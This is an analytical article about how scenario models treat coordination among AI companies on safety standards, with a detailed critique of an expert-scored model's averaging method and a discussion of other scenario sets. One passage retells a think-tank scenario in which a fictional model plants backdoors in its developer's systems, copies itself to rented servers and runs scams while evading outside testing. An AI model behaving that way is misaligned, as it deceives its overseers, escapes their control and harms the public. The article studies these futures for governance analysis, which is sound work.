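# Coordination among AI companies on safety standards as a variable in scenario models and in practice

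## What it means to treat company coordination as a parameter

Coordination among AI companies on safety standards means that frontier developers adjust their safety practices to one another by sharing information, adopting common rules or making joint commitments. Frontier developers are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. Researchers who sketch possible futures for AI sometimes treat the amount of coordination as a variable. Since 2023, executives, lawyers and officials have also been building or proposing real arrangements, including an industry body, public commitments and plans to slow down together.

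Interest in company coordination comes from a worry that competition can lead AI companies to cut precautions they would all rather keep. Testing a model and building safeguards for it take time, and a company that spends the time may lose its place to one that does not. Writers on AI call this pressure race dynamics. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked experts how severe various AI harms could be, and competitive dynamics ranked among the three worst risks, alongside dangerous capabilities and weaponization.

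Katzke (2024), in *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (existential risk), describes five routes to avoiding an AI catastrophe that the researchers Räuker and Aird identified. In one, the leading companies come to care more about safety and coordinate among themselves. In another, states set up an international regime that monitors AI development and prevents the unsafe kind. Katzke notes that the company route assumes the leading firms can regulate themselves effectively, which is a large assumption.

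### Scenario models and their settings

A scenario model describes several possible futures. Its builders choose features of the world that are both important and uncertain, decide which values each feature may take, and combine those values into coherent scenarios. The features are called parameters, or sometimes "dimensions" or "critical uncertainties", and the values are called conditions. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas 2023), a review of the research field, defines the parameters that matter for AI strategy as "features of the world" that largely determine what kind of problem AI governance is.

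Katzke gives an example with two parameters, each with three conditions. The first is when human-level AI arrives (about five years, about twenty years, business as usual), and the second is how difficult it is to make such a system safe (optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic). Together they give nine scenarios, and a strategist can think through a plan in each. Katzke puts the limit of this sort of reasoning at around four to six parameters.

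Larger models need a way to discard combinations. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is based on a set of scenarios that officials built in 2023 from five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), used nine yes-or-no parameters, which gave 512 combinations. The CFG team discarded, for instance, any future in which the United States and China escalate to an AI arms race while AI cannot yet speed up AI research. Both teams drew on general morphological analysis, a method of listing conditions, combining them and removing the inconsistent combinations.

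The British officials assign no likelihoods to their scenarios, which they say are "not predictions". They distinguish risk, which more data or a calculation of probabilities can pin down, from uncertainty, which neither can. Katzke bases the case for scenarios on the record of AI forecasting as of early 2024. Predictions on yes-or-no questions about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a Brier score of 0.207. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers "50%" to every question scores 0.25. In a separate tournament on existential risks, trained forecasters and subject experts argued for months, but their views on AI did not converge.

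Company coordination is also hard to forecast because it depends on decisions a fairly small number of people have yet to make. Katzke observes that a parameter can be fixed for one actor but changeable by another. The head of a frontier developer can influence coordination, but a ministry in a country without such a developer mostly cannot, so its planners do better to ask how their policies would fare with and without coordination. The Government Office for Science leaves British policy out of its scenarios for similar reasons, so that officials can test policies against them.

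Varying coordination also shows how its effect depends on other parameters. CFG includes a parameter for whether a single developer leads its competitors by at least a year, because such a lead could give the leader time for safety research. If that is right, a company with a year's lead can slow down alone and stay first, while companies that are level lose ground by slowing unless their rivals slow too. The same amount of coordination would then matter much more when companies are level than when one has a long lead.

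It is debatable whether company coordination should be a separate parameter. CFG's team started with 25 candidate parameters and kept those that were as causally independent of one another as possible. Company coordination may fail that test. One could argue that it merely follows from how intense competition is, what the law requires and how well the great powers get along, in which case a separate parameter would add no new futures. It also fits awkwardly into Maas's classification, because it partly belongs under "deployment", which covers developers' dispositions, and partly under "governance", which covers existing industry norms. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) does treat it as a separate parameter. The Government Office for Science has a scale for cooperation among nations but none for cooperation among companies.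 The choice depends on whether companies under the same pressure could plausibly behave differently, and the evidence for that has to come from what companies have done.

### What counts as coordination

A safety standard is a stated requirement for testing, safeguards, security or reporting that a developer can be checked against, so a general promise to take biological risks seriously does not qualify. A standard might require outside biologists to test, before a model is released, whether it gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen. The developer would have to hold the model back until its safeguards reduced that help below a stated level. An inspector could check whether the test took place, who ran it and what it showed.

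A definition can also be precise without being usable as a standard. CFG counts guardrails against misuse as sufficient if they prevent, among other things, misuse of AI that kills more than a million people. This works as a description of a future world, but it would be useless as a requirement on a company because nobody could establish a breach until more than a million people had died.

Coordination, then, is developers adjusting their conduct to one another through shared information, common rules or joint commitments. Several things resemble it.

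Safety work inside one company is the easiest to distinguish from coordination. Several developers have published safety frameworks, policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each requires. CFG considered, as a possible parameter, a leading company crossing one of its own thresholds without the safeguards in place, which in theory would oblige it to pause. Whether the company then pauses depends on whether it follows its own policy. Coordination is involved if other developers have committed to respond, or if the company's promise depended on theirs.

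Companies that obey the same law also behave similarly, but each is adjusting to the regulator, not to the other companies. If they would all go their own way once the law was repealed, they were never coordinating. A law can also order or permit companies to write rules together, and the result is then coordination caused by a government.

Collusion is harder to separate from safety coordination, because competitors who fix prices or restrict output are also adjusting to one another by joint commitment. The two differ in what the companies agree about and why, but they can overlap. Companies that jointly hold back a dangerous model are also jointly holding back a product, so the more ambitious proposals raise concerns under antitrust law, the law against agreements that restrain competition.

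The definition excludes similar policies that companies reach without adjusting to one another. Two developers, A and B, might publish near-identical safety frameworks in the same month without any contact between their staff. If both teams had read the same research and hired from the same small pool of specialists, those common influences explain the similarity, and neither developer adjusted to the other. If B's staff instead copied the framework from A's website, B adjusted to A, but A would have done the same had B never existed. Such imitation may do a lot of good, but the definition excludes it too because the adjustment is not mutual.

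A further variant does pass, in which each framework contains a clause under which the company keeps a burdensome safeguard only as long as the other keeps it. The staff of A and B still have not communicated, but each company's conduct now depends on the other's through published conditions that work as a common rule. The common rule is essential because companies can react to each other without coordinating, as they do in a race where each cuts testing for fear of the other.

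An outsider reading the two documents could not always tell whether the companies had coordinated. The difference shows when one company drops a safeguard under pressure and the other either has an understanding to fall back on or does not. So matching policies are weak evidence of coordination. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) supports this point with examples from nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and cybersecurity, where institutions settle in advance who convenes the parties, who escalates a problem and who keeps the different actors aligned. Companies A and B could have identical frameworks and still not know whom to call in an emergency. But the paper also offers some support for tacit coordination, since it argues that transparency without legal commitment may be enough to raise the capacity to coordinate substantially. If so, publishing a framework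 helps, because companies cannot adjust to a policy they have not seen.

### Four questions inside one "degree"

Kilian and colleagues describe their parameter as the degree of coordination on safety standards by AI companies, and they give it three conditions, ranging from falling cooperation to agreed third-party standards. The parameter conflates at least four quantities, although "degree" suggests only one. Each corresponds to a question that applies to any arrangement: who takes part, what do they agree to, who checks compliance, and what does a company lose by leaving?

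It matters which companies participate, as well as how many. One leading developer's absence may matter more than ten signatures, because it gives the ten signatories a reason to hurry. Participants may agree to anything from sharing notes on test methods to a binding limit on what anyone may train. Compliance may be checked by the company itself, its rivals, a government or a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or audits its safety practices. A company that leaves may face brief bad publicity, lost contracts or a fine.

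Participation and enforcement can vary separately. Every frontier developer in the world could belong to a working group that shares test methods but has no inspector and no penalty for resigning. Alternatively, only two developers could give the same outside auditor the power to stop a release, and each post a large bond that it would forfeit by leaving. Ranking these arrangements by how much coordination they involve requires deciding how much weight to give participation relative to enforcement. A modeler who uses a single scale makes that decision without showing it.

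The British scenarios include an example of this, though among states. In the Government Office for Science's Augmented Growth scenario, allied countries align on shared safety standards, which generally keep AI systems technically safe and prevent severe misuse. Cooperation is one of the scenario's highest-scoring features, yet the officials add that confirming whether nations comply with the standards remains challenging. The arrangement is strong on agreement but weak on verification, and the cooperation score doesn't reflect that weakness. A group of companies could easily end up in the same position if they all adopted the pathogen test described above but each graded its own results.

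Cooperation among states needs its own name because it is easy to confuse with coordination among companies. International governance covers norms, agreements, institutions and inspections among states. Kilian and colleagues make it a separate parameter. Its weakest condition is governance that stays reactive or declines, and its strongest includes inspections modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. CFG treats it as a yes-or-no question of whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the European Union and China, adopt a binding framework that restricts the development of AI models above some threshold. The four questions apply here too. CFG's definition is exact about who takes part and fairly clear about what they agree to, and it makes the framework binding, but it leaves open who would check compliance.

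Separate parameters for company and government coordination allow for futures in which companies agree while their governments disagree, or the reverse. The sources differ on how the two affect each other. CFG holds that effective governance will probably need a global framework, because any single actor can push ahead regardless of the risk to everyone else. An arrangement among some of the companies would not remove that problem. But Räuker and Aird's classification treats company coordination as a route that might work on its own. Companies might also develop tests that states later adopt, or a visible industry scheme might make legislation seem less urgent.

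The cases that follow are three ways of modelling coordination and five real attempts, proposals or constraints. They bear on that relation between companies and states, on how well models represent company coordination, and on what produces or undermines coordination in practice.

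## An expert-scored model with a setting for company coordination

Kilian and colleagues set out to map how advanced AI might develop and what each path would mean for international security. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which educates staff of the US intelligence agencies, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They asked experts to score the conditions of 14 parameters, one of which is company coordination, and combined the scores into four possible futures. The model therefore puts numbers on how much it matters whether AI companies cooperate on safety, which scenario writers usually describe only in words. Those numbers support weaker conclusions than they seem to, because the scores were combined by averaging, which fixes in advance how company coordination relates to everything else in the model.

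### General morphological analysis

The method behind the model goes back to Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology who promoted it from the 1940s until his death in 1974. Analysts who use it list every combination of conditions before asking which make sense, so they don't overlook odd but possible ones.

Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2002) illustrates the method with a case from Sweden, which reconsidered its bomb shelter program after the Cold War. Analysts at the Swedish defense research agency set out the policy choices as parameters. One parameter included the option of giving everyone the same quality of shelter, and another listed the places that might get priority. Equal quality for everyone contradicts priority for particular places, so the analysts could strike out every combination that contained both. Ritchey calls this check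 cross-consistency assessment. It is practical because there are far fewer pairs of conditions than full combinations. A problem with 100,000 combinations needs only a few hundred judgments about pairs.

A pair of conditions can fail because it is logically contradictory, too implausible given what people know of the world, or unacceptable on ethical or political grounds. Ritchey leaves the ethical and political objections until later, so that analysts settle what is possible before they argue about what is desirable. In a later overview with the same title, Ritchey (2022) estimates that the check can remove 90 or even 99 percent of combinations. CFG pruned its scenarios in much the same way, by examining pairs and triplets of parameters. Analysts can use the remaining combinations to explore what-if questions, fixing one condition, such as equal shelter quality, to see which choices remain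 open elsewhere. The check covers only whether two conditions can coexist, not whether one causes the other.

Kilian and colleagues adapted the method in five steps:

1. They collected expert scores and arranged all the conditions along both sides of a matrix, so that each cell stood for a pair of conditions.
2. They removed inconsistent pairs and averaged the scores of the two conditions in each remaining pair.
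3. They analyzed the conditions as a network to find groups with strong links.
4. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores.
5. They wrote a description of a possible future for each group.

The adapted version adds the averaging. In Ritchey's version, a group discusses each pair of conditions and decides whether it can exist, while the experts in the adapted version score only individual conditions.

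The 14 parameters fall into three classes. Six concern technological change, such as how capable AI becomes and when. Three concern the social setting, including race dynamics. Five concern control, including the company parameter. The paper describes the control class as the area policy can most directly influence.

Four of the parameters have four conditions and ten have three, so there are 4⁴ × 3¹⁰ = 256 × 59,049 = 15,116,544 combinations, as the paper reports. The paper also gives the total number of conditions as 47, but this is a harmless slip, since 4 × 4 + 10 × 3 = 46. Kilian's survey worksheet, *AI Alternative Futures* (2022), also lists 46 conditions.

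The number of pairs is harder to explain. Kilian and colleagues report that 1,120 scenario pairs remained after they controlled for redundant and inconsistent ones. But 47 conditions can form only 47 × 46 / 2 = 1,081 pairs, and the 46 conditions form only 981 pairs that join two different parameters. The paper's appendix also defines three superintelligence scenarios outside the 14 parameters, and at least some of these appear in the network analysis. Treating them as a fifteenth parameter gives 49 conditions and 1,119 such pairs, one short of the reported total.

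If that reconstruction is right, the consistency check removed almost no pairs except those within a single parameter, such as weak governance with strong governance. The paper's example of an inconsistent pair, a parameter matched with itself, fits this reading.

A real check would have removed some pairs, because the parameters overlap. In the race dynamics parameter's "cooperation" condition, companies and national governments cooperate more, while in the company parameter's "decrease" condition, leading companies cooperate less. A world can hardly be in both at once. Removing that one pair would eliminate a twelfth of all combinations, or 1,259,712. Another race condition, "isolation", describes wide disparities in technical standards, which the company parameter is also partly supposed to measure.

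Ritchey (2015), in *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling*, defends overlapping parameters in models of messy policy problems because the contradictions between them reveal conflicts between different people's points of view. The analysts who worked on the Swedish shelter model learned something by finding such an overlap. But this defense holds only if someone finds the contradictions and removes the combinations that contain them. If the modelers instead average the scores of two contradictory conditions, they get a plausible-looking score for a scenario that can't occur.

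### What the experts scored

The two governance parameters have the conditions below. Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher impact score means a more dangerous outcome.

| Parameter | Condition | What it describes | Impact | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Decrease | Economic competition grows and leading companies cooperate less, which hurts safety coordination | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| Companies | Moderate | Companies and research institutions coordinate more, with joint working groups on safety standards and control measures | 0.29 | 0.54 |
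| Companies | Strengthen | They agree on third-party safety standards and a common framework for technical control measures | 0.12 | 0.49 |
| International | Weak | Preparation stays reactive, or cooperation and norms decline | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| International | Moderate | States have well-established norms on the use of AI and an agreed framework of safety standards | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| International | Strong | States have safety regimes, multilateral agreements, verification and an international body that coordinates them | 0.15 | 0.43 |

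The company parameter is called "Corporate Governance" in the results and "AI Safety Governance" in the appendix. The first name is unfortunate because corporate governance usually means how a company's board and shareholders run it. But by its definitions, the parameter covers relations between companies.

The definitions cover some of the four questions about any coordination arrangement better than others. They roughly specify who takes part (leading companies and research institutions) and what the participants agree to (standards and control measures). "Third-party safety standards" could mean that outsiders write the standards, check compliance, or both. None of the conditions specifies what a company loses by leaving.

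The two scales also start from different points. The lowest international condition includes things staying as they were in 2022, but the lowest company condition is a fall in cooperation, and no company condition covers coordination staying exactly as it was. This makes comparing the two parameters risky. The 0.79 and 0.73 don't necessarily show that experts feared a failure of company coordination slightly more than a failure of international governance, because the 0.79 is for a decline and the 0.73 is for a condition that might involve no change.

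The worksheet's wording raises a more serious problem. Its lowest company condition is a decrease in safety standards, with more competition and less collaboration in brackets. The highest is strengthened safety governance with agreed standards for safe use, and does not mention third parties. Respondents who worked from this wording were rating worlds in which safety standards had already fallen or risen, so they could be expected to rate the fall as dangerous. The gap between 0.79 and 0.12 may then show mainly that experts prefer good standards to bad ones, which tells us little about whether coordination among companies produces good standards. According to *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, a follow-up request for participants, Kilian later added fuller definitions to the survey, so different respondents may have rated different descriptions.

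### Who answered, and how

The authors collected 42 responses on impact and 79 on likelihood. They approached university research groups, AI companies with safety teams, organizations that study existential risk, and published machine learning researchers. They also sought answers at a Stanford conference and on online forums about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Respondents rated their own familiarity with subjects such as AI safety and AI governance, and could choose "unfamiliar". The authors acknowledge a strong Western bias in the sample. It also leans toward people who already worry about AI, who may be more likely than others to see a breakdown in cooperation as dangerous.

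In a forum post also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, Kilian (2022) told readers that they could skip any question and that the impact section was "especially vague and hard to judge". Replying to a comment, Kilian called the survey "rather ambiguous" and a first attempt. The published paper attributes the lower number of impact responses to the speculation these questions required, which many technical experts found uncomfortable.

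Respondents rated impact on a scale from "greatly increase" to "greatly decrease", but the worksheet's instructions were inconsistent about what was increasing. Respondents were told to rank conditions from most dangerous to least, which suggests that "greatly increase" meant more danger. But the instructions also described the scale as running from greatly increasing security to greatly decreasing it, the reverse. Most respondents evidently read the scale the same way, since the averages come out in the expected order. Anyone who read it the other way would have pulled the averages toward the middle.

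Wording effects of this sort can be large. In a RAND review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that different framings of the same definition can shift estimates of the arrival date of human-level AI by ten to fifteen years. Company coordination is, if anything, a vaguer concept than human-level AI.

The likelihood scores can't be read as probabilities of mutually exclusive conditions, because the three company scores add up to 1.42 (0.39 + 0.54 + 0.49) and the three international ones to 1.36. Respondents rated each condition separately on a scale with five bands, from highly unlikely (0 to 10 percent) to highly likely (91 to 100 percent). The question also gave no date, so someone who expected companies to set up working groups first and agree on third-party standards years later could reasonably rate both conditions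 as likely.

The company scores are safer to read as rankings of plausibility than as probabilities, because respondents were not asked to choose among the three conditions. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.42, gives about 27, 38 and 35 percent, but does not turn the scores into probabilities. Read as rankings, the scores indicate that respondents in 2022 thought more company coordination somewhat more plausible than less.

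The experts were much less decided about states than about companies. The international likelihoods differ by only 0.06 from highest to lowest, and all three fall in the survey's middle band, an even chance. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.25, which is a guess, the average of 79 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.03, and gaps of 0.05 or 0.06 could easily be noise. The company scores are spread more widely, with 0.15 between "decrease" and "moderate". An average near 0.5 could mean that everyone thinks the chances are even, but it could also come from two camps that are each confident of opposite outcomes.

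Ritchey warns in the 2015 paper against false resolution, where a model makes finer distinctions than the knowledge behind it supports. His software normally grades a pair of conditions as possible, possible but doubtful, or impossible. Scores to two decimal places, drawn from a five-band scale and an ambiguous question, are a good example of false resolution.

Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead of Ritchey's discussion group because, they argue, a small group suits established problems where expertise is plentiful, whereas AI's future is controversial and cuts across disciplines. A survey does reach more people with more varied views. But in a discussion group, someone would probably have asked whether "third-party standards" meant that an outsider does the checking, and the group would have had to settle it before going on. Anonymous respondents answering alone couldn't provide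 this kind of scrutiny, which Ritchey calls a garbage detector.

### What the averages assume

A pair's impact score is the average of its two conditions' impact scores, and its likelihood score is the average of their likelihood scores. The paper's example pairs human-level AI (0.74 for impact and 0.51 for likelihood) with a competitive takeoff, in which rivals deliberately race to develop AI (0.50 and 0.55). The pair scores 0.62 for impact, rounded to 0.6 in the paper, and 0.53 for likelihood.

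The same calculation for the nine pairs that join a company condition to an international one gives these impact scores:

| | Weak international governance | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies: decrease | 0.76 | 0.565 | 0.47 |
| Companies: moderate | 0.51 | 0.315 | 0.22 |
| Companies: strengthen | 0.425 | 0.23 | 0.135 |

Moving companies from "decrease" to "strengthen" lowers the impact score by 0.335 whether international governance is weak (0.76 to 0.425) or strong (0.47 to 0.135). The drops match because the model averages the scores of the company condition and the international condition. The move lowers the company score from 0.79 to 0.12, so the average falls by half of 0.67 whatever the international score is.

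The table therefore can't show whether company coordination helps, replaces or hinders agreement between states. If strong international inspections made company standards largely redundant, improving company coordination should reduce danger less when inspections are strong. If company standards worked only when states enforced them, it should reduce danger more. Averaging makes the two reductions equal regardless of the evidence. A reader might infer from the equal drops that the experts considered the two kinds of coordination independent, but the experts never expressed a view on that.

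The researchers could have asked the experts to rate the nine combinations in the table directly, which would have added only nine questions to the impact section. They could then have compared the drop under weak governance with the drop under strong governance. Doing this for the whole model would have taken 981 ratings per person, which is too many, but they could have done it for the few relationships that mattered most.

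Averaging also gives every parameter the same weight, so whether companies agree on safety standards counts as much in a pair as which region of the world develops advanced AI first. Moving from weak to strong international governance lowers a pair's impact by 0.29, while the corresponding company move lowers it by 0.335, which makes the company parameter look slightly more powerful. This difference comes entirely from the end points of the two scales, which start from different values.

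Averaging likelihood scores can give results that would be impossible for probabilities. Companies cooperating less (0.39) and strong international governance (0.43) together get a likelihood of 0.41. If these scores were probabilities, the joint probability could be at most 0.39, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely of them is to happen at all. The gap is small here because the scores are close, but conditions rated 0.9 and 0.1 would average 0.5, when their joint probability could be at most 0.1.

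### Which conditions group together

The paper also reports correlations between parameters, based on the average score of the conditions within each one. Some are very high, such as 0.993 between race dynamics and who develops advanced AI. International governance correlates negatively with risk (-0.76) and with AI accelerants (-0.9), which are breakthroughs that suddenly speed up progress.

Averaging a respondent's ratings within a parameter removes the information that matters most here, which is how much the ratings differ between conditions. One respondent might think international governance is vital and rate the impact of its weak, moderate and strong conditions at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Another might think it makes no difference and rate all three at 0.5. Both average 0.5, so the averages don't show that the respondents disagree.

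Correlated ratings would not be evidence that one condition affects another, though Kilian and colleagues suggest that strong links between conditions show how a change in one could influence the other. If some respondents rate everything as dangerous and others rate everything as safe, their ratings will be correlated even for unrelated parameters.

A network analysis of the conditions found two large communities. One contains falling company cooperation, weak international governance, an AI arms race, a fast takeoff (a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or less) and the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years. The other contains the moderate company condition, a condition labeled "safety ideal" (apparently the paper's name for "strengthen"), moderate and strong international governance, cooperation instead of racing, and arrival after more than 40 years.

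The algorithm may simply have separated the conditions that respondents found alarming from those they didn't. The first community contains fast takeoff, influence-seeking AI, falling company cooperation, arrival within 20 years, centralized control of AI, human-level AI, weak international governance and moderate takeoff, all with impact scores between 0.60 and 0.88. The second contains development spread across several leading companies, decentralized AI, arrival after 40 years, and the moderate and strong versions of both governance parameters, all with scores between 0.12 and 0.56. So the grouping doesn't necessarily show that company coordination and international governance rise and fall together, though that is plausible. People who fear both a collapse of company cooperation and a collapse of diplomacy need not think that either leads to the other.

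The four futures come from a separate procedure, k-means clustering. The researcher chooses the number of clusters, and the algorithm assigns each pair of conditions to the cluster whose center is nearest, based on the pair's average impact and likelihood scores. Two pairs with similar scores can therefore land in the same cluster even if they describe different worlds. For example, falling company cooperation with strong international governance scores 0.47 for impact and 0.41 for likelihood, close to the 0.465 and 0.385 for weak international governance with a slow takeoff.

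After clustering, the authors matched each condition to one of four futures and wrote a story for each:

- **Balancing Act** has AI of limited capability, a retreat from globalization, and no advanced AI for more than 40 years.
- **Accelerating Change** has competing blocs and powerful technology companies, with advanced AI arriving in 20 to 40 years.
- **Shadow Intelligent Networks** has many AI systems of modest ability that develop unexpected powers by interacting.
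- **Emergence** has a fast takeoff in a non-Western country during an arms race. The authors judge it somewhat unlikely but extremely dangerous.

In Accelerating Change, the most interesting of these futures for company coordination, blocs of nations compete for dominance in AI and technology evolves faster than institutions can manage. Yet Kilian and colleagues describe safety standards and governance as "in positive territory despite the geopolitical environment". They explain that some conditions in this future correlate negatively with its dominant ones, which allows combinations that scenario writers rarely consider.

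The scores suggest a more mundane reason. According to the paper, respondents rated several ingredients of this middle-of-the-road future at or above 50 percent for likelihood. Moderate coordination has the highest likelihood of the three company conditions, at 0.54, and moderate governance the highest of the international ones, at 0.49. Rivalry and improving standards could easily appear in the same story because respondents found each fairly plausible on its own and did not have to judge whether the two would last together.

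Companies that compete fiercely for customers could still share methods for testing dangerous capabilities, because an accident at one company could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. But a company that was falling behind could withdraw its engineers from a joint working group, and the others might follow. Choosing between these possibilities requires an account of companies' incentives, which the scores don't include. In the scenario, power also shifts from nation-states to corporations. If that happened, an agreement among companies might matter more than a treaty, but the averages give the two the same weight in every future.

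### Exploring instead of predicting

Kilian and colleagues present their model as a way to understand the range of possibilities, not to predict specific outcomes. The forum post describes scenario modeling as a way to work out "what could potentially happen rather than what will happen". The paper, published in *Futures* in August 2023, calls forecasts of specific trajectories untenable.

This defense answers some of the objections. It doesn't matter much that the likelihoods sum to 1.42 if they are only meant to separate more plausible conditions from less plausible ones. It also isn't a fault that Accelerating Change combines things that seem not to belong together, because one aim of the method is to uncover unfamiliar combinations. Ritchey, too, wants analysts to stay open to pairs that at first seem implausible or just strange.

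The disclaimer about prediction is less convincing as a defense of the averages. Someone exploring the future of AI governance would want to know what happens if companies cooperate while their governments don't. Ritchey's method would at least establish whether the two conditions can coexist and what else could be true in such a world. The Kilian model returns an impact score of 0.425, the midpoint between a good score for companies and a bad score for states. Because the pairs were grouped by these midpoints, the averaging also affected which futures the model produced.

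The scores also date from 2022, when respondents considered the arrival of advanced AI in 20 to 40 years much more plausible (0.66) than its arrival within 20 (0.42). Experts have since come to expect advanced AI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that the median expert forecast for AI that outperforms humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They found that central estimates for general AI from prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in the 2030s. Respondents who expected advanced AI that soon might rate company coordination quite differently, but it is hard to say in which direction. They might be more pessimistic about rivals finding time to agree, or more confident that fear would bring the companies together. The scores also predate the arrangements that developers have built since 2023.

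## A scenario set without the parameter, and a game in which players set it

Two other projects treat company coordination differently from the expert-scored model. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, left it out of the parameters behind its five scenarios, so the writers decided what the companies do in each one. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, teams of players act as governments and AI companies and decide whether to cooperate.

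### From 25 candidates to nine

All 25 of the think tank's candidate parameters had passed a test of decision relevance: a change in any of them could alter a large decision, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains. The team then narrowed them down by causal independence, calling a candidate "upstream" if it mattered mainly by influencing other parameters and "downstream" if other parameters largely determined it. It classed a global recession as upstream because a recession would work by cutting off developers' funding, and job losses as downstream because they depend on what AI can do.

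Nine yes-or-no parameters survived. Four describe the technology:

- whether AI agents can reliably carry out office tasks of more than five steps
- whether they can speed up AI research at least threefold
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- whether anyone knows how to make AI systems share their developer's goals once people can no longer judge the systems' work

Three of them describe who has the technology: whether a developer has a year's lead, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether the weights of a very large model are publicly available. The other two describe what governments do: whether at least 20 countries or regions have a binding agreement, and whether the US and Chinese governments are racing each other with huge national projects.

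The published tables list only 22 of the 25 candidate parameters (nine kept, ten upstream and three downstream), and company coordination isn't among them. It could be one of the three missing candidates, but the team gives no reason for leaving it out.

The team classed the closest entry, a leading company crossing one of its own safety thresholds without the required safeguards, as upstream. They were unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on, and thought that if it did stop, this would mainly affect which developers lead and the chances of a treaty.

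A similar argument would put company coordination upstream of other parameters, since joint standards would matter mostly through better guardrails, better alignment or easier treaty negotiations. But independence is a matter of degree, so the team had to choose a cutoff, and some of the nine parameters it included would fail the same test. It included guardrails partly because a misuse disaster could change the odds of an arms race or a treaty, and it says open models limit how far one developer can get ahead.

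Leaving coordination out has advantages. A tenth yes-or-no parameter would have doubled the combinations from 512 to 1,024. The nine existing parameters also have definitions that an observer could check, at least roughly, whereas the experts who scored "strengthened" company coordination may have understood the term differently from one another.

No two of the scenarios differ only in whether companies coordinate, so a policymaker who wants to know whether an agreement among companies would leave more time for a treaty has to infer the answer from scenarios that also differ in many other ways. The parameters also do not clearly capture a joint project by companies, because the definition of a front-runner covers a private company, a government effort and a multilateral consortium, but does not mention several companies pooling their work.

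The choice of reviewers may have made this gap harder to notice. The team consulted 20 experts from academia, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation to keep commercial interests out. This was sensible, but it also excluded the people best placed to say how a company would react if a rival proposed a joint safety standard. However, at least one reviewer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously worked at OpenAI.

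### What the companies do in "Diplomacy"

Of the stories in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), "Diplomacy" deals most with companies and safety. It opens with three leading American developers whose models are improving faster than anyone's ability to control them. Around New Year 2027 one of them, the fictional FrontierAI, voluntarily gives its latest model to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation for testing. The testers find that the model could greatly speed up work on a synthetic pathogen if someone got around its guardrails. They ask for more time, the chief executive agrees, and a staged release begins in September with the center's conditional approval.

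Late in 2027 FrontierAI discloses that the model, Nova, had planted backdoors in the company's internal systems months earlier. One instance has since used a backdoor to copy itself to rented servers, where the copies stole about $140,000 through scams. The outside testing had missed this. The US president calls on American companies to pause further deployments, and governments hold a summit in early 2028. At the summit, the leading companies and the research community commit to sharing alignment techniques openly, even when secrecy would give a competitive advantage.

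A year later EthosAI, the most cautious of the American companies, announces that it can no longer make its newest model safe enough to release. Its filters catch 95 percent of attempts to get around the model's restrictions, but a single success could help terrorists build a bioweapon. The team had set aside a similar event as an upstream driver, but here it changes the course of the story. EthosAI asks the US and Chinese governments to ban all models above a certain capability, including those that companies use only internally.

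EthosAI appeals to governments and doesn't propose that the other developers stop alongside it. The story then turns to the two presidents, with no account of FrontierAI's response. The presidents agree to restrict public releases of more capable models but let companies keep developing them internally.

Most of the cooperation among companies in this story therefore comes after a government has acted. The clearest case of coordination is the commitment to share alignment techniques. The story specifies who makes it and roughly what they promise, but not who would notice if a company withheld its best technique or what that company would lose. Only a 2031 treaty settles those questions. Under it, companies need a license to build models up to a set level of capability, and licensed companies must use standardized alignment techniques and accept audits and on-site inspections. Only a few companies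 obtain licenses, and many people worry about how much power those companies have.

The story splits in 2029, and both branches start with the same commitment to share research. In "Licensed Utopia" the collaboration succeeds, and researchers learn to detect when a model is being deceptive. In "Unstable Pause" alignment research lags behind, partly because models stop reasoning in text that people can read. The agreement between the two presidents makes this worse because it prevents companies from releasing their strongest models, so safety institutes outside the United States and academic labs have only older or weaker ones to study. Here an agreement between states hinders cooperation on safety, a possibility that the averaged scores in the expert model could not represent. The scenario describes how events might go and is not evidence that they would.

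The parameters don't capture much of this. The deal between the two presidents would count as no agreement, because it involves two countries instead of 20 and mostly limits releases instead of development. The parameters also wouldn't capture the companies' commitment to share research.

In one ending of another scenario, "Big AI", three American companies dominate the market and coordinate to resist regulation. When the European Union tries to tighten its data protection rules, they warn that they might reduce their service in Europe or leave, and the EU weakens its proposal. They later threaten to stop operating in US states that want to audit AI systems used in hiring and lending. The companies could use the same relationships and meetings to coordinate on safety standards. This future would score highly on a parameter that measured only how closely companies work together, so the parameter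 would also need to specify what they are working together on.

### Four futures for governments

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four futures that differ in what governments do. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that believes the current course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe. They rate each future on four dangers, using their own judgment. One of these dangers is "lock-in", in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

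| Future | Who controls frontier AI | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States build the means to stop dangerous development, and eventually use them | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | The US government races for global control | High | Low | High | High |
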